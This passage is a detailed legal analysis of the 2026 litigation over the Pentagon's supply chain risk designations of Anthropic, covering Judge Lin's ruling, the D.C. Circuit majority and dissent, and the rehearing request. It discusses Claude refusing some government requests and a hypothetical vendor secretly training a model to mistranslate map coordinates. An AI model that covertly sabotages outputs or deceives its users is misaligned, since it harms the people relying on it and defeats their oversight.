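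| President exceeded his powers | The President's post | Anthropic lost |

Anthropic conceded that four of the defendants, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, had done nothing to carry out the orders. Those four defendants won on every claim.

### Retaliation for speech

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

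The government argued that the case involved a contract position, not speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had publicly discussed what limits should apply to military AI and surveillance. She cited a 2018 Supreme Court case about public employee unions, which held that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern. She also cited a 2024 case in which a New York regulator pressed insurers to stop dealing with the National Rifle Association. The Supreme Court held in that case that officials can violate the First Amendment by attacking a speaker's business relationships.

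The government did not dispute that its actions would discourage speech. In a supporting brief, 38 people working in AI said the actions discouraged professional debate about the risks of advanced systems.

Lin relied mostly on the officials' own words to determine their motive. Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and both he and the President had accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the military. She took the accusation to mean public pressure, since the private talks had been courteous and Amodei had offered to help the Department change vendors. But the President also complained in his post that Anthropic wanted the military to obey its terms of service, which is an objection to the contract. Emil Michael's risk memorandum is better evidence for her conclusion, because it lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its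 risk level had risen.

The government said it would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without consequences, and that officials acted only after the refusal. Lin replied that the Department had accepted the two restrictions for two years and had recorded no concern about supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press.

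Lin also relied on the government's own filings, in which its lawyers said the Department feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. From this, she concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by accepting the Department's terms.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum of February 24, when Hegseth offered Anthropic that escape. He demanded a contract term and did not ask the company to stop talking to reporters. Lin also gave weight to the timing of the two posts, which came a day after Amodei's public refusal, but Hegseth had chosen the deadline before Amodei published it. The government could therefore reasonably argue that the refusal alone would have led to some kind of exclusion. A silent refusal seems less likely to have led to the same public denunciations and a ban on all business with military contractors.

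### The looser standard for contractors

The government has more freedom to respond to the speech of people who work for it than to the speech of other people. Courts weigh its interests against the speaker's under the Pickering test, named after Marvin Pickering, a teacher whose school board fired him for criticizing it in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court extended the test to government contractors in a case brought by Keen Umbehr, a Kansas trash hauler.

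The government argued that this test applied because it had acted as a customer. Lin held that the test covers decisions such as ending or refusing a contract, but the government had barred Anthropic from all federal work and told private companies not to deal with it. The government also meant these measures as a warning to others, which she considered an exercise of governing power.

At the hearing, she asked about a government that put up a billboard telling others not to do business with a drone company. Parloff reported that the Justice Department's lawyer, James Harlow, accepted that this would look more like regulation but maintained that a warning aimed only at other contractors would still fall under the looser test.

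Lin held that Anthropic would win under that test too. The company had spoken about limits on the government's use of advanced AI, a matter of public concern, so the government had to show that its interests outweighed the company's right to speak. Harlow mainly argued that the military cannot take a model apart to check it, as it can a rifle. He said the Department therefore has to trust the developer and may treat the developer's statements as evidence of its intentions.

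The government was right that courts allow speech as evidence of intent. If a supplier announced that it would corrupt its next model, the First Amendment would not require the Department to install that model. But Anthropic had announced nothing like that, and Lin found no basis for thinking it planned to interfere. She added that the measures were far too broad for the danger, since they covered agencies with no national security work and private business unrelated to the military.

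The problem of breadth applies mainly to the two posts. The Section 3252 designation covers only purchases for national security systems, which makes it much closer to an ordinary purchasing decision. Lin judged the three actions together and wrote that the government had conceded this was correct, although Harlow had complained at the hearing about lumping the defendants together. A court that considered the designation separately might well apply the looser test.

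Lin also asked Harlow whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. Harlow declined to answer yes or no. Lin wrote that his response showed where the government's argument could lead.

### No notice and no emergency

Lin decided the due process claim under the rule the D.C. Circuit had applied to Hesai nine days earlier, which required Anthropic to show both damage to its reputation and the loss of a legal right. She found both, because the designation treated the company as a potential "adversary" of the United States and the three actions took away its right to be considered for government work.

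The government cited news reports from April and June about Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that the company's reputation was intact. Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was already blocking the measures by then. The government also argued that some agencies had not yet complied with the orders when she issued the injunction. She answered that what mattered was what the orders told agencies to do.

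The judge then had to decide whether the government should have heard from Anthropic before acting. Courts weigh the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the burden of a fuller procedure. Here the risk of a mistake was high, because Michael mainly feared interference during an operation, and Anthropic could have addressed that fear in a letter if officials had asked.

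The government can act without warning when a warning would defeat the purpose, for instance when a suspected terrorist group could move its money before officials froze it. Lin saw no comparable urgency. The Department decided when to install any new model, so a future version could not harm it unless it approved the installation. Secrecy did not prevent a warning either, since the government later filed the whole administrative record publicly. Hegseth had also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which left plenty of time for written notice and a reply.

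The government replied that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or sue afterward, and that Section 3252 lets officials limit what they disclose. Lin held that following the statute does not excuse the government from following the Constitution. But she did not strike down Section 3252 or require advance notice for every use. She wrote that acting without notice will often be lawful, because the target is foreign or the danger is immediate. Her ruling protects domestic companies that do significant business with the government when officials cannot show an emergency.

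### Why open terms are not sabotage

Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" through its contract terms, and that this "triggers the legal definition of supply chain risk". Lin rejected this argument. She read Section 3252 as concerning "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms".

Sabotage, malicious functions and subversion all involve someone interfering with a system. The word "covert" does not appear in the statute, and a person can sabotage a machine in plain view, but a disclosed contract term does not change the software. The customer can see what the supplier objects to, so the Department could read Anthropic's two restrictions and buy something else.

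In court the government relied more on a prediction that Anthropic might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. It said the company's hostile statements and its questions about a military operation showed this risk. This is a better argument, because the statute covers what an adversary "may" do. Lin answered that the government had not explained the "inferential leap" from open disagreement to secret tampering. She wrote that Anthropic differed from other software vendors only in having asked questions and publicly defended its position.

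The question about the military operation was potentially the government's most important evidence. At the hearing, Lin asked whether the Anthropic executive might just have wondered if using Claude was a good idea. Harlow said the record ruled that out and that the prime contractor had also become concerned, but that the details were not suitable for the public record. In her ruling, Lin found that the record did not show what had worried the executive. Judges can review sensitive material privately, and Anthropic's lawyer suggested at the same hearing that another sensitive subject be discussed that way. The government could probably have offered to share the details with Lin in private.

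Lin accepted that courts should defer to the Department's predictions about security, but still required some articulable basis for suspecting sabotage. Otherwise, she reasoned, a secretary could exclude any supplier he found arrogant or difficult, and the legal protections for contractors would mean little. An appeals court could agree with her definition of sabotage and still accept weaker evidence that it might happen.

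### The missing steps

Hegseth's determination repeated the statutory wording that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and Michael later swore that the Department had considered alternatives, but neither document listed any. Hegseth also sent congressional committees six identical notices that lacked the discussion of alternatives Section 3252 requires. Lin inferred that the Department had not seriously considered less intrusive measures.

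The risk assessment also came from the wrong official, since the Department's rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over AI assessments after reorganizations in 2025. Lin answered that the Department had not changed its rule and that Michael had not claimed the intelligence official was unavailable.

The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision and Congress had not asked for more information. Lin held that an error is harmless only if it clearly had no effect on the procedure or the result. She wrote that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information. The government's argument also somewhat undermined its claim that he had weighed the evidence before deciding.

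These errors are the easiest for the Department to fix. Harlow told Lin that the Department would likely correct any procedural oversights and reach the same decision. A new assessment from the intelligence office and a real discussion of alternatives would satisfy this part of Lin's ruling, but they would not supply evidence of sabotage.

### Pretext and the "very close" email

Agencies have to give their real reasons for a decision. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason appeared contrived. Lin reached a similar conclusion about the stated reason for the designation.

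Hegseth signed the determination two business days after announcing its result. The government argued that officials may start with a preference, citing a 2022 case in which the Supreme Court accepted an agency's second decision to end a border policy. Lin pointed out that the agency had taken six weeks to reconsider.

Almost all the documents supporting the designation came after Hegseth's announcement. The exception was a vendor's report on Anthropic dated February 26, two days after the ultimatum, and Lin found no evidence in it of the risks the Department claimed. The government also weakened its case by shifting from fears about interference during an operation to fears about future updates.

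Lin also pointed to an email in which Michael told Amodei they were "very close" on a new contract. Michael sent it on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation and two days after he himself had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Courts normally review an agency's decision only on the administrative record, which did not include this email. Lin considered it under an exception for evidence of bad faith, but wrote that she would have found pretext without it.

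The email is better evidence of pretext than of retaliation for speech. If the department believed a supplier might poison its models, it would hardly sign a new contract with that supplier the next day. It might, however, use a designation to get better terms, whatever the supplier had said in public. Lin thought Michael was pursuing a deal while his superiors made a public example of the company. That is plausible, but the email fits hard bargaining at least as well.

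### The boycott and the President

Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case, because the government conceded that no statute authorized it. The remaining question was whether the ban was a final decision that a court could review. Under the usual test, a decision is final only if the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences.

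The government said the post had no such consequences. Lin held that it did, because the secretary had issued a command that took effect immediately and had never withdrawn it. In March the government's lawyer had also refused to agree to an order blocking the ban and said the Department would "take action as needed". She reasoned that if an agency's lack of authority put its orders beyond review, courts could never stop the agencies that most clearly exceeded their powers.

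Lin thought it was a close question whether Hegseth's instruction to designate Anthropic was also a final decision. She did not have to resolve it, because she held that the designation was unlawful whether considered alone or together with his post.

Anthropic lost on the question of the President's powers, but this changed little in practice. The President was not a defendant, and Lin could still bar the agencies from carrying out his order because it violated the First and Fifth Amendments. When the government objected that a court cannot issue a declaratory judgment against a president, Lin answered that her order would apply to the agencies.

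### What the Department may still do

In a separate order on relief, Lin declared the three actions unlawful and barred the government from enforcing the directives, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. She also canceled the designation, the ban on commercial activity, and the steps agencies had taken to carry out the President's order.

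The government had asked Lin to return the designation to the Department for correction but leave it in force, as the D.C. Circuit had done with Hesai's listing. Lin refused because Hesai's case involved only procedural errors, while in this case the Department had also misapplied Section 3252. Her earlier injunction had been in force for five months, and the government had not shown that it caused any harm. She also denied a request to delay the new order by seven days.

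The judge also issued a permanent injunction because she thought agencies could resume enforcing the President's post if she only canceled the designation.

The Department can still choose another AI vendor by lawful means, as MeriTalk noted. Harlow had told Lin at a July hearing that the Department expected to finish phasing out Anthropic's products by September 30, and her judgment did not require it to reverse the phase-out. Anthropic's lawyer said at the same hearing that most agencies were still working with the company, that two had paused their contracts, and that he knew of none that had canceled one since the March injunction.

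Lin also sent the designation back to the Department, which could try again. To do so, it would have to consider milder measures and, unless it could show an emergency, give Anthropic notice and the unclassified evidence. It would also need some reason other than the company's public disagreement to expect sabotage. Anthropic's lawyer did not object to sending the matter back, because he saw no way for the Department to make a lawful designation.

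The judgment did not reopen defense work to Claude, because the Section 4713 designation remained in force.

### Criticism of the ruling

The America First Policy Institute, which had filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, criticized the judgment the next day. Thayer agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", but still thought she had underrated operational uncertainty. The institute argued that a vendor that can withhold, alter or set conditions on important technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

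A well-meaning restriction could fail a military user at a bad moment, which is a real problem for a commander. At the hearing, Harlow cited Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an example. Lin considered the incident mainly as possible evidence of bad intent and paid less attention to the risk for military users.

But a risk without intent to sabotage is hard to fit into Section 3252, which requires an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. The criticism is a better argument for refusing to buy Claude, which Lin allowed, or for asking Congress for a broader law. It also does little to justify the ban on unrelated business, because a commander's software does not become less reliable when a military contractor uses Claude to answer civilian customers' questions.

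### The Ninth Circuit

In April, the government appealed the preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court paused the appeal at the end of that month to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision in the other case. The government must file a motion on how to proceed within 21 days after that case is resolved, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which listed the appeal as ongoing in October. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25, but Anthropic requested a rehearing, which may have postponed the government's deadline.

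The Clearinghouse summary, last updated on October 19, mentions no appeal of the August judgment. The government ordinarily has 60 days to appeal a final judgment, so it still had about a week left then. A final judgment normally replaces a preliminary injunction, so the April appeal alone would probably not be enough to overturn Lin's permanent order. The Ninth Circuit would not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, which interpreted a different statute and has no authority over California's federal courts.

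## The appeals court ruling that upheld the second designation

On September 25, 2026, four weeks after Judge Lin's judgment, a panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 that the Department of Defense could exclude Anthropic under Section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the statute differently.

### Two petitions and a refused stay

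On March 9, Anthropic filed its first petition, No. 26-1049, challenging Defense Secretary Hegseth's March 3 determination that the company posed a supply chain risk. After Anthropic responded to the designation, Hegseth decided on June 3 to keep it, and Anthropic filed a second petition, No. 26-1162, against that decision later that month. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, called the second petition protective, meaning that Anthropic filed it in case the June decision counted as a separate action. A company has only 60 days to sue, so without the second petition Anthropic might have defeated the March decision and still faced the June one. The court joined the two cases on June 24.

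The same three judges had refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. According to Bloomberg Government, they accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", so they set a fast schedule. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprinted much of the unsigned order, which described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. The free speech claim failed in September on the same view of the facts. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the April order a "resounding victory for military readiness", MeriTalk reported, although such an order does not settle whether a designation is lawful.

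### How much the judges deferred

CCIA, a technology trade group that opposed the ruling, said the majority gave the Department "more deference" than an agency usually gets, because the case involved "assessments of national security".

In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means rather than accept an agency's reasonable reading, and the D.C. Circuit majority worked through the definition of supply chain risk on its own. Deference helps the government instead with predictions, such as how Anthropic might train its next model and how much harm a refusal could do during an operation. According to a summary of the case, Katsas concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" and that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job.

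Judges have sensible reasons to defer on such predictions, since they don't plan military operations and would have no good way to test a model themselves. But it is very hard for the company to disprove a prediction about a model that doesn't exist yet.

### "Manipulate" and "deny" without a bad motive

Under Section 4713, a supply chain risk includes the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to "deny" its function or use. Anthropic argued that Congress was describing hostile states and other bad actors. The majority relied on the verbs' ordinary meanings. According to CCIA, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow".

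With those meanings, the definition covers Anthropic. Anthropic is a legal person, it controls Claude's design by training it, and it trains Claude to decline certain tasks. It could therefore design a future version so that the Department can't use it for something the Department needs. Katsas did not doubt that the company had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes.

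The wording gives this reading some support. Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" and nowhere else in the list, and the adverb would be unnecessary if every verb already implied malice. A supplier could also "extract data" from a customer without malice, just to improve its product.

The definition covers too much if its verbs are read neutrally. Every software company controls its product's design and decides what the product won't do. A company whose program locks when a subscription lapses is refusing to allow its use. The definition also covers manipulating a product's design so as to "otherwise manipulate" its function. If "manipulate" has its dictionary meaning in both places, this describes most engineering, because engineers control how a product is built in order to control what it does.

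A defender of the majority could reply that the definition is only the first requirement. Hegseth also had to find that exclusion was necessary to protect national security and that milder measures were not reasonably available. An accounting program with an expired license would presumably fail both tests. But judges defer most on those findings, whereas they could check whether a narrow definition was met without second-guessing the military.

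### The evidence the majority accepted

Katsas found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion in Claude's past refusals of requests from government users and in the dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

Some of the most useful evidence for the government came from Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit quoted chief science officer Jared Kaplan's explanation that training makes Claude follow "normative principles" such as respect for privacy and political freedom, and Amodei's description of a model with its own "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic says these things to reassure people that Claude is safe, but a military customer could reasonably take them to mean that the supplier has already decided which orders its product should refuse.

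Anthropic argued that it cannot access a model after delivery, but this did little to help its case because the majority was concerned with later versions. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the risk memorandum, had warned that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights", which it can do in any version it has not yet delivered.

The connection between the contract and the model is weaker, because Anthropic's two prohibitions were contract terms, which don't change what Claude does. The Department had to predict that Anthropic would train similar limits into a later version. Katsas concluded that the Department "reasonably feared" this for functions it "deems contractually authorized and necessary" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The word "deems" means that the risk includes tasks that the Department thinks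 the contract allows and Anthropic thinks it forbids.

A customer could reasonably have that fear about a supplier that had just refused its terms. But the Department tests each version before installing it, and those tests would probably reveal a refusal to do a common military task. There is good evidence that Claude might not do everything the Department wanted, but weaker evidence that the Department would discover a new restriction too late.

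### Why the majority accepted a complete exclusion

On less intrusive measures, Bot Mutiny reports that the majority thought Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a "granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor. Katsas wrote that such an inquiry would have meant "delay, expense, and uncertainty".

This view is reasonable, because refusing direct purchases alone would have left Claude inside other companies' products. But the more widely contractors use a product, the longer a use-by-use inquiry would take, and the easier it becomes to justify excluding the product altogether. Oddly, a supplier that does well in the defense market would then have less protection than one that sells a single program to one office.

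The Department could have taken some milder steps without investigating each use. For example, it could have told contractors to keep the version of Claude they had and install new ones only with its approval. That would have directly addressed the danger of an altered update, though it would have left contractors with an aging model.

It is also unclear whether the "clean break" explanation was the Department's or Katsas's. Judge Lin had found that the Department's papers for the parallel designation listed no alternatives. In August, the D.C. Circuit had said in the case of the Chinese drone maker DJI that courts may judge an agency only on the reasons the agency gave. The majority followed that rule if the Department gave this explanation in its March documents, but Anthropic would have a good objection if Katsas inferred it from what Hegseth did.

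### Notice after the exclusion

Hegseth had used the exception for urgent cases to Section 4713's 30-day notice requirement, so Anthropic could respond only after the exclusion had taken effect. The company argued that nothing had been urgent enough to justify this, but the majority held that any mistake was harmless. As Bot Mutiny reported, Katsas wrote that a company that had "already mounted a failed challenge" could not show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped, so the June decision that Anthropic had taken care to challenge helped the government.

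People who have already announced a decision are usually less open to persuasion than people who haven't, and Hegseth had called his decision final on February 27. His later rejection of Anthropic's arguments may not show that he would have rejected them beforehand, although sending the case back so that he could reject them again does sound pointless. The ruling also makes the 30-day rule difficult to enforce. An agency that wrongly claims urgency can hear the company afterward, reject its response and then tell the court that the error made no difference. A company could avoid this only by getting a ruling before the agency finished reconsidering. Anthropic asked for a quick ruling in March but did not get one in time.

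The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claim to advance notice, because it thought the Department needed to move quickly and could hear from Anthropic later. That urgency is difficult to reconcile with the 180 days the Department gave its own offices to remove Claude. The government has a better argument about new work, since every week of delay could have let another contractor build Claude into another system, and the exclusion stopped that immediately.

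The ruling is also in some tension with the same court's decision for Hesai, the Chinese sensor maker, five weeks earlier. Hesai won because the Department should have let it respond before listing it. The next day, according to the D.C. Circuit's docket, Anthropic's lawyers sent the panel a new decision, very likely that one. But the Hesai judges refused to call the error harmless because Hesai had never had a chance to respond, whereas Anthropic had responded and lost. The Hesai panel also saw less urgency, since the Department was listing the company for a second time and was not removing its product from systems in use during a war.

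### A contract refusal or protected speech

*Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (Setty, 2026) reports that the Department, in its May brief, rejected the charge of retaliation and said Hegseth had acted within his discretion. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. It said the Department acted because Anthropic refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because Anthropic supported more regulation of AI.

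Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, since it was about a contract term. But Anthropic had also spoken publicly about the contract dispute, and Michael's memorandum counted that against the company. An official could object to press interviews about a negotiation without caring what the company thinks about regulation. The majority's contrast between a contract term and support for regulation therefore doesn't fully answer a complaint based on Anthropic's statements about the dispute.

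Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that companies could become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Department. If refusing a contract term can justify exclusion regardless of what the supplier says in public, a company that refuses a term and then complains publicly will have trouble proving whether it was excluded for the refusal or the complaint.

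### Henderson's dissent

Henderson read the same definition and thought that "manipulate" took its meaning from the words around it. It comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In that context, she wrote, it refers to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She found support in the legislative history, which CCIA summarized as a concern with "nefarious actors". On her reading, a supplier that openly restricts how its product may be used is not manipulating it.

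She was particularly worried that the majority's definition would apply to ordinary contract restrictions. Under that definition, she wrote, a contractor that can enforce a restriction the Department dislikes poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Bot Mutiny quoted her description of the choice the next AI developer would then face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not think Congress had meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product.

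The Supreme Court's decision in *Fischer v. United States* (2024) supports her argument about the list. The Court interpreted a criminal law against tampering with records that also applied to anyone who "otherwise obstructs" an official proceeding, and held that the specific examples limited the general phrase. Katsas had favored a narrow reading of that law when the case was before the D.C. Circuit. The comparison is limited because courts have special reasons to read criminal laws narrowly, and FASCSA does not impose prison sentences.

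Her reading has gaps too. The list includes "extract data," which doesn't necessarily involve subversion. Requiring deception could also exclude a supplier that openly threatened to cripple its next update unless the Department paid more. Most people would call that sabotage, so a court could probably still cover it under "sabotage," the first verb in the list, but then deception can't be essential to every item.

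The legislative history is also less decisive than she and Frazier would like. It doesn't show that legislators considered an American supplier with strong views about how customers use its product, and in 2018 few people would have imagined the Department depending on one. Still, if Congress wanted to give agencies so much power in contract disputes, it's surprising that nobody seems to have said so.

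### A hidden fault and an open restriction

Suppose Tolk, the invented translation company, secretly trains its model to mistranslate map coordinates in messages about one country. Both readings clearly cover this, since Tolk has deliberately altered the product, hidden the change and damaged the command's work. Henderson's reading would apply even if Tolk believed it was preventing a war, because she asked whether an act was intentionally subversive and deceptive.

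The readings could still lead to different results if the command had only suspicions, for example if testers found the error but couldn't tell whether it was deliberate. Henderson would presumably want some evidence that Tolk, or someone with access to its model, might deceive the command. The majority's definition wouldn't require officials to show a bad motive. An accidental mistake would still be hard to call manipulation, since "skillfully" controlling something suggests doing it on purpose. But Tolk's past behavior and its ability to change the model might be enough to support a prediction of manipulation.

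Suppose Tolk hides nothing. It sells the command a license for translating documents and states on the first page that nobody may use the product to choose targets. It also trains the model to stop when it recognizes a targeting request. The majority would very probably call this a supply chain risk, because Tolk uses its control over the model's design to prevent a use. Henderson would not, because the command knew about the limit before it bought the license.

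The majority's position is less certain if only the license restricts use and the model itself will translate anything. The definition covers a product's distribution and operation as well as its design, and a license term does "decline to allow" a use. Henderson's warning depends on the majority's reading covering such terms. But Katsas relied heavily on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, and a later panel could limit the ruling to suppliers that build their limits into the product or have shown that they might. That would protect many ordinary software licenses but few AI developers, since nearly all of them train their models to refuse something.

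The command also needs different remedies in the two cases. It can't negotiate over a fault it doesn't know about, so a power to exclude Tolk quickly is valuable. If the restriction is printed, the command can negotiate or buy from someone else, unless Tolk's model is inside a product from Brandt, the integrator, and the officers using it have never seen Tolk's license. Even then, the command could require Brandt to disclose such limits.

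### How far the two courts disagree

The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under Section 3252, but that they did not control its review under the broader law, Section 4713. Both courts may therefore have read their own statutes correctly. CCIA wrote that the D.C. Circuit "found the opposite" of what Judge Lin had found, which goes too far with respect to the definition of supply chain risk.

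| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open restrictions on use | Not sabotage or subversion | Can be manipulation, whatever the motive | Different statutes |
| Evidence of risk | No basis for expecting secret tampering | Ample support for expecting Claude to block needed tasks | Different statutes and more deference |
| Less intrusive measures | The Department had not seriously considered any | The Department could choose a clean break | More deference, and perhaps a different record |
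| Missing notice | Unlawful, because there was no emergency | Harmless under the statute, and constitutional because speed mattered | Partly the record, partly direct disagreement |
| Reason for acting | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term | Mostly direct disagreement |

The courts also considered different government actions. Lin, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, reviewed the Section 3252 designation together with the President's post and Hegseth's post banning commercial activity. Those posts were much broader than a procurement decision and full of complaints about Anthropic's attitude. The petitions in Washington challenged only the Section 4713 designation and Hegseth's refusal to withdraw it. Some of Lin's criticisms concerned rules that don't apply to Section 4713, such as the Department's rule about which official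 must assess a risk under Section 3252.

These differences don't fully explain the conflicting rulings. Hegseth signed both determinations on March 3 after the same dispute with Anthropic, and Michael's memorandum supported both. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for Hegseth's actions, while Katsas concluded that Hegseth acted because of the company's refusal, not its advocacy. Both conclusions could be right if Hegseth would have excluded Anthropic anyway but was harsher because of its speech. But Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation as retaliation too, and it's hard to see why Hegseth would have had a retaliatory motive for one determination and not the other.

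Lin and the majority also disagree about urgency. Lin saw nothing that prevented the Department from sending Anthropic a letter and waiting for a reply, while the majority thought the Department could act first and hear from Anthropic afterward. This disagreement does not depend on the definition of supply chain risk or on the extra words in Section 4713.

The two statutes use the same language about less intrusive measures. Lin wanted evidence that officials had considered alternatives, while the majority accepted an explanation of why alternatives would be slow and uncertain. Different documents might explain part of this difference, but the rest is probably due to the majority's greater deference, since a judge who trusts the Department's judgment about what is practical will ask fewer questions about the options it rejected.

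### What each order leaves in force

The Department can obey both courts. It cannot enforce the Section 3252 designation or Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, and civilian agencies cannot carry out the President's order to stop using Anthropic's technology. But the Section 4713 designation is in force. As Huamani reported, the Department can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar the use of Anthropic's products in defense work.

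Whether a defense contractor can use Claude therefore depends more on the type of work than on the type of company. An aircraft maker can use it for its airline customers and its own accounts, but not on a military contract. Separating the two kinds of work can be expensive when the same engineers do both. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely. Neither court requires contractors to do so, but a company that can't reliably separate its projects might decide that stopping is cheaper. Anthropic could then lose some of the civilian business that Lin's order was meant to protect.

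The exclusion may not be permanent. Section 4713 requires a yearly review, so Hegseth or his successor should have to revisit the designation around March 2027. The Department could also withdraw it if Anthropic accepted different terms.

### The request for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel, or all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny, the company argued that the majority had let the secretary act against contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive" and had excused him from giving the notice Congress required. It said the case raised "questions of exceptional importance" and that the ruling conflicted with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit, as well as with Lin's ruling. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's warning that American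 companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands. The Department told CNBC that it doesn't comment on pending litigation.

Anthropic is right that the case is important, partly because Congress allowed only the D.C. Circuit to hear challenges to Section 4713 exclusions. No other appeals court can disagree with the majority's reading of the law, and every agency can rely on that reading unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court rejects it. The Supreme Court often waits for appeals courts to disagree before it takes up a question, which makes the full D.C. Circuit's decision even more important here.

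The conflict with Lin's ruling is a poor reason for rehearing. Appeals courts mainly worry about conflicts with their own decisions and those of other appeals courts and the Supreme Court. Lin is a trial judge who interpreted a different statute, and the majority said it did not disagree with her reading. Anthropic would do better to rely on Hesai, because two panels of the same court took quite different views of when a company should get a chance to respond.

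There are also good arguments for leaving the ruling in place. Federal rules discourage rehearing by a full court, and a majority of the active judges must vote for it. The government could argue that the case depends on unusual facts, including a war and a product that its maker has trained to refuse some requests. Anthropic has already had one chance to change Hegseth's mind. Judges who dislike the broad definition might prefer to wait for a case about an ordinary software license, where the supplier would be more sympathetic and the security interest smaller. That could take a long time, because a company that saw what happened to Anthropic might accept the Department's terms.

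In October, Leon Panetta and other former national security officials urged the full court to take the case. According to Law360, they argued that Anthropic's position strengthens the government's lead in AI. Catholic theologians also supported the request, saying that the company's position conforms with church teaching. Both arguments could help persuade judges that the case is important enough to hear, though neither helps much in determining what "manipulate" means.

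Morse expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases in eight years is a small sample, and someone looking for reversals is more likely to notice them than the many panel rulings the full court left alone. The dissent and the apparent conflict with Hesai are better reasons to think Anthropic has a chance.

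If the court grants a full rehearing, it will normally set aside the panel's judgment while it reconsiders. That wouldn't by itself let contractors use Claude on military work again, because Hegseth's determination bars that use and would remain in effect until a court suspended it or struck it down. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. As of November 20, the D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case.

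## Proposals to widen, narrow or keep the power

After the September ruling, an agency can use Section 4713 against an American supplier that openly restricts how its product may be used. Supporters of the ruling think a military needs that power. Critics of the ruling would limit the power to saboteurs and companies under foreign control. A compromise would let officials exclude a domestic company, but only after a warning and an independent assessment, and the company would have quick access to a judge.

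### Excluding any supplier that reserves control

The Department and the America First Policy Institute argue that elected officials and their appointees should decide how the country fights. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, and Congress can cut off funding, but neither can dismiss a company's executives. Thayer objected to vendors that want "the benefits of becoming embedded in military systems" while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

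The argument is strongest against a supplier whose product is already embedded in military systems, because a refusal does much more harm once units depend on the product. If a company refuses to sell at all, the military can buy something else. The argument is weak against a newcomer whose restrictions officials read before they bought anything.

Under Secretary Michael Duffy gave Congress a more technical reason, saying that continually updated AI services create unique vulnerabilities, according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on Anthropic blacklist and AI procurement rules*. The hearing summary carries a warning that it may contain errors. Duffy was responding to Representative Sara Jacobs, who had asked whether the Department considered narrower options, such as canceling the contract or issuing new purchasing guidance.

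Supporters of this position mostly need Congress to leave Section 4713 unchanged. For the government to use Section 3252 in the same way, they would have to get Judge Lin's ruling overturned or persuade Congress to add open restrictions to the definition of supply chain risk.

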